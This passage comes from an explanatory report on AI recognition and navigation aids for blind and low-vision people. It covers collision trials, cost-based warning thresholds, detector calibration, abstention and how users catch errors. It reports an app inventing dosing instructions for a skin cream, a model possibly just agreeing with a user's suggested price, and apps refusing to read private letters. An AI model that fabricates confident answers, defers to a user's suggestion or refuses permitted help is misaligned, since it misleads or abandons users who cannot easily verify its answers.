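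Smaller tests also found fewer contacts. In *Low-Cost Ultrasonic Range Improvements for an Assistive Device*, 20 totally blind people averaged 4.5 involuntary contacts without an ultrasonic aid and fewer than one with it. With *EchoSee*, a phone app that turns a 3D scan of the surroundings into sound, contacts fell from 181 to 109, but the six participants were blindfolded and had no other help in the comparison runs, so the gain would probably be smaller for a cane user. BuzzClip did not reduce contacts. Among the devices that did, the reductions range from about 37% to more than 75%. The smallest comes from the randomised trial in daily life, which makes it the best figure to use for planning.

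### Why a buzz can be enough

The chest camera and NOA's obstacle mode do not name objects, and Mobilio's user hears only beeps. People still hit fewer things with each of the three. Most systems with published accuracy figures for naming objects have no collision figures.

To avoid a collision, a pedestrian needs to know that something is in the way, on which side and how soon. If a warning doesn't have to name the obstacle, barrier posts and branches, which are missing from detectors' vocabularies, are no harder to warn about than other objects. Such a warning is also short, and the length of the signal matters more than anything else in the time budget. A device that reports only things on a collision course leaves out most of what users have said they would rather not hear about.

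A device isn't useful just because it leaves out the obstacle's name, as BuzzClip shows. Research on the smart walker led to a similar conclusion, that detecting an obstacle helps only if the signal makes the user avoid it in time.

Object names still matter for other decisions. From "something ahead", a pedestrian can't know that a light is red or the pavement is closed, or whether an obstacle will move if they wait. Mobilio also depends on recognition internally, since it has to distinguish pavement from road before it can plan a path. None of these trials compared the same device with and without spoken names in the same people, so it isn't known whether names would prevent additional collisions or cause some because they take longer to say.

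## When the system should speak and when it should say it does not know

A collision warning can leave out the obstacle's name, but the device still needs a threshold for how likely an obstacle must be before it warns the user. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the user. Mean average precision gives every mistake the same weight, so it can't guide that choice. This also makes the first part of the fourth premise false, which was that the score reflects the mistakes that hurt and the system signals when it may be wrong. A developer can make up for much of this when setting the threshold.

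### Setting a threshold from the cost of mistakes

Suppose a program calculates a probability p that a branch hangs across the path at head height. If it warns and there is no branch, the pedestrian stops for nothing, at a cost of C_false. If it stays silent and there is a branch, the pedestrian walks into it, at a cost of C_miss. On average, a warning costs (1 − p) × C_false and silence costs p × C_miss, so the program should warn when

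p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If hitting the branch is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the device should warn whenever the probability of a branch is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, even when the branch is probably not there. The factor of 20 may be too low. In the survey that Pittet and colleagues cite, 7% of blind and visually impaired people said that hazards made them fall at least once a month.

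Now suppose the same person holds up a box of tablets and asks what it is. If the app declines to answer, the person has to ask someone else, which costs C_silence whatever is in the box. If the app answers, the name is wrong with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_wrong. The app should answer only when

p > 1 − C_silence ÷ C_wrong.

If taking the wrong medicine is 50 times as bad as having to ask, the threshold is 98%.

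An app that warns about obstacles and identifies medicines needs a very low confidence threshold for obstacles and a very high one for medicines. With a single threshold of 0.5, it would not mention a branch that was 40% likely to be there, and it would name a medicine that had almost a 50% chance of being something else.

The same two formulas give very different thresholds for other tasks in this table. All the costs are invented.

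| Task | Assumed costs | Speak when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Branch at head height | A miss costs 20 times a false alarm | 5% |
| Keys on the counter | A miss costs 4 times a false alarm | 20% |
| Barrier that the cane will find anyway | A miss costs twice a false alarm | 33% |
| Tin of fruit | A wrong name costs 4 times silence | 75% |
| Tin of fruit, with a peach allergy in the house | A wrong name costs 100 times silence | 99% |
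| Medicine | A wrong name costs 50 times silence | 98% |

Two users could photograph identical tins when only one of them has an allergy, so a developer can't choose the right threshold for answering from the photo alone. The app would have to ask users about allergies, or let them mark questions where a mistake would be dangerous.

The first formula also assumes that a warning always prevents the collision. If only half of warnings come in time, a warning avoids half of C_miss on average, and the threshold for the branch rises to 1 ÷ 11, or 9%. Slow devices should therefore require a higher probability before warning than fast ones.

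The medicine threshold is hard to reach. GPT-4.1 fully identified 98.5% of the products in Garg's unflawed photos, which just meets the threshold, but only 75% of those in the flawed ones. An app could still use such a model for medicines if it could select the answers most likely to be right and withhold the rest.

### Rare hazards and constant warnings

Pedestrians usually have no hazard in front of them, so even a good detector gives mostly false warnings. Suppose an app checks 10,000 video frames, 20 of which show a hazard. If it detects 95% of the hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other frames, it will give 19 correct warnings and about 100 false ones.

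| | The app warns | The app is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the frame | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No hazard | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |

Only 19 of the 119 warnings (16%) are true. If the app checks two frames a second, 10,000 frames last 83 minutes, and the pedestrian hears a warning roughly every 42 seconds.

The system is right much more often when it stays silent (9,880 of 9,881 frames) than when it speaks, mostly because hazards are rare. A device that never spoke would be right in 99.8% of the frames.

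If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, these warnings are worth giving, because 16% of them are correct and the break-even point is about 5%. They prevent 380 units of harm for every 100 they cause. This calculation assumes that the pedestrian responds to the hundredth warning as promptly as to the first. But people who hear mostly false alarms respond to fewer of the true ones, and more slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Spoken warnings also mask the traffic sounds that a blind pedestrian needs, even when the pedestrian ignores the warnings.

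Suppose a false warning does the same harm whether or not the pedestrian stops. The app then does more good than harm only if the pedestrian acts on more than about 26% of warnings (100 ÷ 380). A pedestrian who acted on 16% of them, matching the share that are true, would avoid about 61 units of harm but still suffer the 100 from false warnings.

Requiring a detection in two consecutive frames before the app gives a warning may not help much. If half of the false alarms persist for several seconds, about 50 of those will remain. The app will also keep about 18 of the 19 true warnings, so the share of warnings that are true rises only to 27%.

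The system may help more if it warns only about things on a collision course, as Pundlik's chest camera does. That removes many false alarms, as well as correct detections that the user doesn't need.

### When a score is not a probability

Both formulas need a probability, but a detector returns a confidence score, and the same score can mean very different things. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a search for people in 4,400 forest images that contained none. At a threshold of 0.25, the open-vocabulary detector GLIP gave about 21 false alarms per image, with at least one in every image. OWLv2 gave none before the researchers adapted it to such scenes and few afterwards. Some of that difference may come from OWLv2's scoring scale, since its predecessor, OWL-ViT, often gives correct boxes scores below 0.10.

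A detector is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors cope with new kinds of images, describes both overconfident detectors, which give high scores to detections that are often wrong, and underconfident ones, which give low scores to detections that are usually right.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort detections into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that are right, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

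error = sum over bins of (detections in the bin ÷ all detections) × |average score − share right|.

Suppose a detector makes 100 detections. Sixty have an average score of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. The other 40 have an average score of 0.5, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, or 10 points. The detector is overconfident at the top of its range and underconfident in the middle.

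#### Repairing the scores

A developer can often correct a detector's scores without retraining it. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes temperature scaling, the standard method for classifiers. The developer divides the network's raw output by a number T, the temperature, before converting it to a probability. For a yes-or-no score s, the raw output is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). A score of 0.95 has a raw output of 2.94. With T = 2, this becomes 1.47, which gives a corrected score of 0.81. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled photos not used in training.

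Temperature scaling with a single T doesn't change the order of the scores, so it has no effect on mAP. It also leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it could not have corrected the middle bin in the example. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the raw outputs up or down. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve of any shape from scores to observed results.

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on 14 detectors, using a strict version of the error in which a score has to match how well the box fits the object. Isotonic regression reduced errors on COCO photos from between 10.6 and 34.4 points to between 6.7 and 8.9, and the detectors stayed about as accurate as before. The errors of the open-vocabulary detectors GLIP and Grounding DINO fell from about 13 and 14 points to 7.7 each.

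The correction worked less well for rare objects. On LVIS, which has about a thousand classes, the error fell from around 25 points to around 17. For a rare object such as a white cane, developers have few examples to learn how reliable a given score is.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) also found that detectors typically give unreliable uncertainty estimates without correction after training. A threshold of 0.5 on an uncorrected score may therefore correspond to almost any probability that the detection is correct.

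#### Why a correction fails on other photos

Kuzucu's team also showed how much a calibration correction depends on the photos used to fit it. Deformable DETR, a detector related to DETR, had an ordinary calibration error of 12.8 points on COCO photos. Isotonic regression cut the error to 1.3 points when fitted on other COCO photos, but raised it to 14.2 when fitted on Objects365, a different collection of everyday photos.

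A correction is based on how often each score was right on one set of photos. For example, detections that score 0.8 might be right 80% of the time on sharp Flickr photos but only 55% of the time on blurred, half-framed photos of tins taken by blind people. The correction uses only the score, so it treats both kinds of photo alike.

Even if the calibration photos looked like frames from the street, the score would mislead if hazards were more common in the photos. Suppose the hazard detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and half the calibration photos show a hazard. Then 99% of its warnings on those photos are true, so the developer could fairly attach "99%" to each one. On a street where 20 of 10,000 frames show a hazard, only 16% of its warnings are true. A developer who knows how rare hazards are can correct the score by multiplying the odds of a hazard before the warning,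 20 to 9,980, by 95 (the recall divided by the false-alarm rate), which gives a probability of 16%. But the hazard rate will differ between a quiet suburb and a street full of roadworks.

Other tests have found the same weakness. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a program that reads handwritten and printed digits had an error of 1.5 points on the kinds of images it was trained on and 16.2 on a new kind. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) covers detectors that locate objects in three dimensions for self-driving cars. On degraded images, corrected detectors were hardly better calibrated than uncorrected ones. The paper's own correction, which also accounts for how unusual the input is, did consistently better. An assistive app could similarly lower its scores for photos that it measures as blurred or dark.

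A detector can be well calibrated in bad conditions and still be inaccurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Kuzucu's tests in fog, where the correction improved the scores but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear weather. According to the paper, a threshold tuned on familiar photos also does not guarantee any particular miss rate in changed conditions.

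#### What a calibration score leaves out

A low calibration error can hide missed objects, the mistakes that matter most in the street. A missed object has no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so the usual calculation leaves it out. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) shows that a developer who picks the confidence threshold with the lowest calibration error may choose one close to 1.0, where the detector reports only the few objects with very high confidence scores.

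A detector does not estimate the probability that a space is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that developers therefore have no such estimate to recalibrate. So no correction would let a pedestrian know how far to trust the device when it reports nothing.

Kuzucu and colleagues note that most evaluations count only detections that score at least 30%, so they leave out the range around the 5% threshold for hazards. For medicines, a developer who wants to be confident that answers are right 98% of the time needs about 150 correct answers in a row.

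Kuzucu's team also found that, at working thresholds, Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested, finds 77.3% of the objects in COCO photos, and 89.9% of its detections are correct.

### Objects the program has no name for

Calibration assumes that the right answer is among the names the detector can give, so its confidence score can be badly wrong for objects outside its vocabulary. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Dhamija and colleagues, which found that detectors often give such objects a known name with very high confidence.

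Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced what happened to 15,704 objects outside the 20 classes a detector was trained to recognize. The detector drew a good box around 67.3% of them and labeled each of those as one of the 20 classes, because it had no other labels. It called trucks "car" 66% of the time. Users would not hear all of these wrong names, because some of the boxes would have scored too low for an app to report.

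Calling a truck a car does a pedestrian little harm, but mistaking an unfamiliar medicine for a familiar one could do great harm.

#### Adding an "unknown" label

Developers can add a "not known" label for objects that match none of the known classes, but the detector may then fail to report those objects. When Zhang's team added this label, the detector stopped giving most unfamiliar objects false names, but it also stopped reporting them. The detector keeps only 100 boxes per image, and it gave higher "not known" confidence scores to patches of empty background (median 0.84) than to unfamiliar objects (median 0.69). Background boxes therefore crowded out the objects, and only 0.52% of the unfamiliar objects remained in the output.

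The team then trained the detector to estimate how well each box fits an object of any kind, and to keep the boxes that fit best. This raised the share of unfamiliar objects that it found and labelled as unknown to 43.5%, while its score on familiar objects fell by less than a point. This is a large improvement, but the detector still fails to flag more than half of unfamiliar objects.

The less an unfamiliar object resembles those a detector was trained to recognize, the more likely the detector is to overlook it. Montoya's team tested three families of detectors, including YOLOv8, together with methods for spotting doubtful detections. When the unfamiliar objects resembled known ones, as a zebra resembles a horse, the systems correctly flagged about 14% of them and mislabeled many others as the similar object. For the least similar objects, most methods flagged only about 3%, and the systems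 mostly ignored the rest.

An "unknown object" report can also be wrong. According to *DualMem* (2026), only 9.1% of the unknown reports from PROB, a strong detector of this type, matched an unfamiliar object that people had labelled. Familiar objects made up 23.9%, and 46.3% matched no labelled object. People don't label everything in a photo, so some of that 46.3% were probably real objects. Even so, an app that announced every such report would soon tire its listener.

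#### A broader name

Sometimes a less specific answer is safer than either a guess or silence. If a label is partly hidden, "a tin of fruit" may be 99% likely to be correct when "pears" is only 60% likely. The broader answer gives the user reliable information and lets them ask which fruit it is.

Zhang's team built a version of this for unfamiliar objects. Their program arranges classes in a hierarchy and places an object it cannot name in a broader group, such as "vehicle" for a bus. In a test with 60 known classes and 20 unknown ones, it chose the right group for 49.5% of the unfamiliar objects it found, or 26.7% of all the unfamiliar objects in the test. It isn't good enough to rely on yet. "Vehicle" would also be a poor answer for someone about to step into the road, who needs to know whether it is moving.

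### Models that answer in sentences

Vision-language models usually give no confidence score for a developer to correct. They do calculate a probability for each word they write, but it is split among phrasings such as "keys", "a bunch of keys" and "a key ring", so a low probability may only mean that there are several ways to say the same thing. Apps that use commercial models often don't have access to these probabilities.

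A single answer can also contain both correct and incorrect claims, and one score for the whole answer would not show which are which. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) lists typical mistakes. A model may describe a family picture in an empty frame, read "6mg" as "8mg", or leave out a warning on a medicine label.

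When a detector reports something that is not there, the error is one word with a box, but a vision-language model can invent a whole set of instructions. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) cites a 2026 report by the American Foundation for the Blind that quotes someone who asked an app how to use a medicine. The app answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", but the product was a tube of medicine for the skin.

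#### Models that rarely say they can't tell

Current models too rarely abstain, or decline to answer, when a picture lacks the answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of videos of physical events. In one video of each pair the outcome is clear, and in the other a single change, such as something blocking the view, makes it impossible to know. A model scored well only if it answered the first correctly and abstained on the second. The best of 16 models scored 0.292 out of 1.

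The models' internal numbers often contained enough information to tell whether a question could be answered. A simple program that read them could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of up to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also recognised impossible questions about four times as readily when the problem was in the text as when it was in the picture. So better vision alone may not get models to say they do not know, and developers may have to change how models use the information they already have to produce an answer. The videos differ greatly from a kitchen counter, but asking what is in a tin with its label turned away is the same kind of question.

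One easy improvement is to let the model answer that it cannot tell. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on questions about foggy scenes, with the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At 7.8 metres' visibility, four of the models chose that option for 85 to 97% of questions.

The wording mattered for some models. One of the four chose a plain "I don't know" only 53% of the time in the same fog. A fifth model chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of questions about clear images, so that answer is useless as a warning from this model. Developers therefore need to test their exact wording on their exact model, and again after each update.

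#### Too much silence

An app can avoid wrong answers by refusing to answer, so its refusals need to be tested separately. *Dr. No* (2026) found that standard methods of measuring uncertainty improved a model's handling of unanswerable questions mainly by making it refuse more often, including when it could have answered. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, produced more correct refusals for a similar loss on answerable questions, although the best standard method still did better on one of the paper's measures.

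In the medicine example, a wrong answer has a penalty of 50 units and a refusal has a penalty of 1. Suppose a user asks 100 questions about medicines and the app would get 80 right. Answering everything gives a total penalty of 20 × 50 = 1,000, and refusing everything gives 100. If the app answers only the 60 questions it is surest of and gets one wrong, the total is 50 + 40 = 90, barely better than never answering. With no mistakes in those 60, the total would be 40. So for medicines, almost all the benefit depends on whether the app can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

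For low-stakes questions, the same app should answer nearly everything. Suppose a wrong answer about a tin is four times as bad as no answer, and the app would get 20 of 100 questions wrong. Answering all 100 is then as bad as leaving 80 unanswered, which is better than refusing all 100.

### Telling the user about doubt

Besides giving a confident answer or none, apps could express doubt in words or as a number, or offer several possible answers. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) summarises a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, which found that the major commercial systems do not indicate how reliable each answer is and lack hazard warnings that take priority over the device's other tasks. The review proposes adapting the system to the task, which fits the opposite thresholds for branches and medicines.

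General warnings, such as Be My AI's advice not to rely on it for medicines, don't help a user decide which answers to check, because they apply equally to every answer.

Hedged wording is the simplest cue, and blind users notice it. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who heard a single description gave "suggestive" or uncertain language as their reason for doubting 5 of the 24 claims they flagged. But one participant judged a chart description very reliable because it didn't say "perhaps" or "there may be", and that description was among those with the most factual errors. A model's wording depends on its training as well as its evidence. Choudhary's team, for example, penalised their model for phrases such as "appears to be". That makes sense for a short street warning, but it also removes a cue some listeners rely on.

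Numerical confidence scores would be clearer if they were accurate. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes scoring the quality of vision-language models' explanations, partly to help blind users judge when to trust them. The paper warns that users might rely too much on the scores, and it leaves thorough testing with blind people to future work.

#### Showing where the models disagree

Some blind people already run a photo through several apps and compare the answers. Chen's team built a tool that does this automatically and tested it with 15 blind and low-vision people who already used such apps. Nine were totally blind, and six had some light perception.

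The team chose nine pictures that were likely to cause trouble, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. Some were maps or charts, some were poor photos, and some called for an opinion. Three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each described every picture three times.

Each participant got three pictures with one description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with a merged version. The merged version had a single description that kept the alternatives, such as a table top of marble, glass or wood, with a count of how many descriptions supported each. It also had a summary of where the models agreed, where they disagreed, and details that only one model included. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

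| Result | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flagged claims that were wrong, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Flagged claims that the picture couldn't confirm, in total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| How reliable the answer seemed, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With one description, participants flagged very little and rated it highly reliable, although the team had chosen the pictures because models find them hard. With the merged version, they flagged nine times as many wrong claims. They also flagged more correct claims, but these made up a smaller share of all flags.

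The study probably exaggerates how much the tool would help in daily life. The researchers told participants to look for errors, gave them several minutes, and used only difficult pictures. Nine descriptions also contain more errors than one. The study didn't count all the errors in the descriptions, so nobody knows what share the participants missed. The lower reliability ratings suited these pictures, but on an easy photo the same tool might make people doubt a correct answer.

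Disagreement between models was participants' reason for 112 of the 118 flags with the merged version. One participant doubted a correct claim about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Agreement can mislead too. For the badly framed Sprite Zero in Garg's test, Chen's tool would usefully have reported a disagreement, but the count would have been three to one for Pepsi Zero.

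Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, and 13 found the full list too much to take in through a screen reader. They differed on how to express the level of support. Five preferred to hear which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, and four wanted no indication. Two preferred phrases such as "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous.

Comparing answers suits the medicine box because the person holding it has time to listen, but a pedestrian doesn't. Even adding "possibly" to a warning takes perhaps half a second, during which someone walking at 1.2 metres a second covers 60 centimetres. A device could instead buzz briefly for anything above the 5% threshold and speak only when it is much more certain of an obstacle, so the user can tell from the type of signal how certain the warning is. For live video, Chen and colleagues suggest a softer voice or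 a higher pitch for doubtful claims, but they have not tested either.

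## Whether the user can catch the mistake

A program that makes mistakes can still be a reliable aid if its user notices them in time. A sighted person who doubts an app can look at the object, but a blind person has to check the answer another way, such as by touching, smelling or shaking the object, comparing the answer with what they already know about it, taking a second photo, or asking another app or person.

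Absurd mistakes need no checking, because nobody holding a tin of soup will believe that it is a pair of shoes. But if an app identifies a can of diet cola as ordinary cola, the can has the right size, shape and ring pull, and very nearly the right weight. (A can of diet cola normally floats in water and ordinary cola sinks, but few people keep a bucket by the fridge.)

Recognition programs mostly confuse things that look alike, and these tend to feel alike too, because manufacturers sell different flavours of a product in the same packaging. So touch is least likely to reveal the most common mistakes.

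### A test in people's homes

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many mistakes people catch. The 12 participants were aged 32 to 70. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light, and four were legally blind, some of whom still used their remaining sight. The researchers delivered the study materials to participants' homes and watched through camera glasses on a video call.

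Each person had 15 food and drink products of the kinds used in Kacorri's earlier study, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, apricot and mango sparkling water, and dill and oregano. They photographed each product with the URCam app, heard a name, and judged whether the name was right and how certain they were. Then they repeated all 15 in a different order.

URCam answered "Don't know" if its highest confidence score was below 0.4 or if the entropy of its scores was above 2.0. Entropy measures how widely the confidence is spread, from zero when one product has all of it to a maximum when all 15 have equal shares. This rule withholds a name when the confidence is spread over many products, but not when two lookalikes share nearly all of it. With 0.50 for Diet Coke and 0.45 for Coca-Cola, the entropy is at most about 1.4, so the app announces "Diet Coke" even though Coca-Cola scored almost as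 high.

The names were right 76% of the time, and participants caught 49% of the errors on average. The table scales the paper's average counts to 100 answers. The counts add up to 29.5 answers per person instead of 30, so the table's figures differ slightly from the published percentages.

| | User accepts the name | User rejects the name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name is right | 74 | 3 | 77 |
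| Name is wrong | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Checking reduced the share of wrong names from 23% to 14% of those that people accepted.

How certain people felt hardly helped them catch the wrong names they had accepted. They were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct names they accepted and about 84% of the wrong ones. Ignoring the accepted names they doubted would have lowered the share of wrong names among those they relied on only from 14.4% to 13.6%.

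Missed errors also make an app seem more accurate than it is. Participants rejected 14% of the names the app gave, so someone relying on their own judgement would conclude that it was right 86% of the time, about nine percentage points above its actual accuracy. Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were difficult to identify.

#### The second attempt

Practice made people faster but no better at catching errors. Their average time per decision fell from 6.8 seconds in the first round to 4.2 in the second, and the share of errors they caught fell from 51% to 46%. With only 12 people, that drop in errors caught could easily be chance. The paper describes no feedback between the rounds, so participants had little to learn from, as is usual at home.

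Participants became less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different name the second time. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app identified both cans of sparkling water as apricot. She knew the set contained one apricot and one mango, a clue that someone with a cupboard of mixed cans wouldn't have.

#### Trying again after "Don't know"

URCam answered "Don't know" for about 8 of each person's 30 attempts. It typically did so about twice before giving a name. People usually responded sensibly, by turning the product to show another side. But the task required them to keep trying until they got a name, which weakens the protection that "Don't know" provides.

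Suppose an app responds to photos of a hard-to-recognise tin with "Don't know" 60% of the time, the right name 25% of the time and a wrong name 15% of the time. Someone who takes one photo has a 15% chance of hearing a wrong name. Someone who keeps trying until the app gives a name has a 37.5% chance (15 ÷ 40). The app could reduce some of this added risk by requiring two matching answers after a "Don't know".

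#### How far the result carries

The participants had some advantages over people using an app in daily life. They knew which 15 products they might be holding, and they were looking for errors. But they hadn't bought the products, so they couldn't use their memory of what was in the cupboard.

URCam's recogniser was also much weaker than the models in today's apps. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are probably near misses. Suppose it makes five mistakes in 100 answers and the user catches one. Four get through instead of 12, but the user believes that the app is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 95%, and has even less reason to check.

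### Trust in answers that sound right

Over-reliance on wrong descriptions was a problem before chatbots. Hong and Kacorri cite MacLeod and colleagues, who studied groups of 6 and 100 blind people in 2017 and found that they tended to trust automatic captions of social media pictures even when the captions were wrong or made no sense. Hong and Kacorri also cite research in which people who could only listen to a speech recogniser's text missed more than half of its errors.

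Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues rated the trustworthiness of their app at 3.76 out of 5 on average, although 22% of its answers to questions were wholly or partly false. Low ratings usually came from people who could check an answer straight away. When one participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, the app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, the participant might have rated the answer as trustworthy.

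*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the University of Maryland study of Be My AI that Mirchandani reported in October 2026, collected 418 exchanges from 11 blind people, first in a lab and then over ten days of everyday use. Participants often recognised a wrong answer because it contradicted something they already knew. One heard that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and knew it couldn't be that old. But a few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which were hard to check.

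Participants reported that at least 79% of the diary exchanges achieved their goal, but some of those answers may have been wrong without anyone noticing. In the lab, one participant told the app its answer was helpful although she hadn't been able to find the door with it. Long answers are also harder to check. In the diaries, the median exchange had 10 words from the user and 160 from the app.

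#### Harm that people know about

*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, analysed a 2025 survey that included 290 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions. Of these, 61 (21%) said that a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One had used AI to help with tax forms and would have filed seriously wrong information without checking with a person.

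Among blind people, 51% use descriptions daily, compared with 9% of sighted users, so blind people have more chances to be harmed. That could explain much of the gap in reported harm. But people can report only the mistakes they found out about, so the true share who have been harmed is probably above 21%.

In the same survey, 59% of disabled people and 52% of nondisabled people called AI descriptions mostly accurate. For AI captions, which turn speech into text, the figures were 50% of disabled people and 59% of nondisabled people. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues infer in *The AI Quagmire* (2026), quoted by SmarterArticles, that disabled people detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions.

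The explanation is plausible, since a deaf person can often compare a caption with the speaker's lips. But about nine in ten of the disabled caption users could hear, so the figures are weak evidence about deaf people. Blind people may also rate descriptions highly because the usual alternative is no description.

### Whether users adapt

Many blind people know their apps make mistakes and adjust how much they rely on them. "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%," said one participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), adding that they would double-check. People interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) described verifying information before using it at work. The Maryland participants mostly used Be My AI in familiar places and when they weren't in a hurry, which gave them time to notice that something was wrong.

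This kind of caution works when the user knows beforehand that a mistake would be serious. That is obvious with a medicine box but not with a tin of fruit. If an app identified a tin of peaches as pears in a household with a peach allergy, nothing in the answer would show that it needed checking. Knowing that an app is sometimes wrong also doesn't help the user identify the wrong answers. One participant in *More Than Just Access* caught a bad measurement only because they knew the subject.

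Users also have trouble learning from experience, because they don't always blame the app. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* describes participants who put low-stakes errors down to their own aim or lighting. They might then take another photo of a clear label and trust the second answer more, thinking they have fixed the problem. By contrast, *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites a study in which some visually impaired people said they would put a navigation aid away after an error, without deciding whether it was at fault.

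Many people don't check at all. Hong and Kacorri's interviews covered 20 cases of one person using one app, and in nine of them the person never verified the results. More than half of the 86 people in Garg's survey rarely or never checked with a sighted person. Skipping the check can be reasonable for a tin of soup, since checking every tin would take longer than the app saves. But people who don't check can catch only the mistakes they notice without any effort.

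### Second opinions with the same fault

Taking another photo or opening another app is the easiest deliberate check, but either can repeat the mistake. A new photo can fix blur or bring a missing word into view, but the same model may still confuse two similar packets. A second app uses a different model, but if it gets the same photo with half the label missing, it has no more information than the first.

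Checking one app against another can be much less reliable when both make the same mistakes. Suppose two apps each identify 90 of 100 tins correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right about 81 tins and wrong about only one, so when they agree they are right about 99% of the time. Now suppose both apps give the same wrong name for six tins, perhaps because the labels are turned away from the camera, and their other mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 92 tins and be wrong about six of them, or one in 15, compared with one in ten for a single app.

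Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this example. The apps give different names for about eight tins, and each app is right about roughly half of them, so the user should check those tins another way. When Chen and colleagues tested their comparison tool, 14 of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description. However, A11y Paradise, a website that summarises accessibility research, describes a study in which agreement between AI models sometimes gave people false confidence because the models made the same mistakes.

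Asking the same app again may also be unreliable if the question suggests an answer. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a Maryland participant asked whether it was actually $69.99, and the app then gave the right price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had looked at the picture again or simply agreed with the user. Asking it to read the price again one digit at a time, without suggesting an answer, would have been a better test.

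The best checks use a different kind of evidence from the detector's. A barcode reader looks up the product's number in a database, so similar packaging doesn't confuse it, although one person in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey said that it sometimes fails on packages from discount shops. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants found that shaking a tin distinguishes broth from diced tomatoes. A blind person can also put a rubber band round a tin of peaches while a sighted person is there to identify it, so that they can recognise it later.

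Blind users can check a report of keys by touch or a report of a barrier with a cane, but they can't easily confirm a report that nothing is there. They would have to search the whole counter by hand to find keys the detector missed, and they would discover a missed branch by walking into it.

### Asking a person

A user can switch from the AI to a video call with a sighted person, either a Be My Eyes volunteer or an agent from Aira, a paid service. According to SmarterArticles, Be My Eyes had more than ten million volunteers and over a million blind or low-vision users by March 2026. Unlike a still photo, a live call lets the helper ask the user to turn a tin or move closer to the light, and the helper is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model. A helper can still misread small print, or fail to mention a warning because they don't know it matters to the user.

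A call also takes time and makes the user depend on someone else. A person identifying tins for dinner may not want to call a stranger about each one. Most of Hong and Kacorri's participants reviewed their photos without sighted help. Three asked people nearby, and one used a remote service.

#### What stays private

The American Foundation for the Blind's summaries of its findings can seem to conflict on privacy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Series* page describes "a clear preference for human interaction when privacy is at stake". But according to Hanuschock and Silverman, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would choose AI over a human reader for sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users would if the tool shared them with a technology company.

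The answer depends largely on where the picture goes. Be My AI sends photos to OpenAI, which makes it more like the second case, while a model that runs entirely on the phone could satisfy the first. Users can't avoid the problem just by being careful about what they photograph. Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) points out that blind people will inevitably include private objects in some pictures by accident, such as a bank letter beside the keys on a kitchen counter.

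Refusals by AI models can also force people to give up privacy, since someone whose app won't read a private letter may have to show it to a neighbour. In the diary study, 91 of the 551 entries contained sensitive content. The app refused to read some participants' letters but read another's salary letter aloud in full.

#### When the app should offer a person

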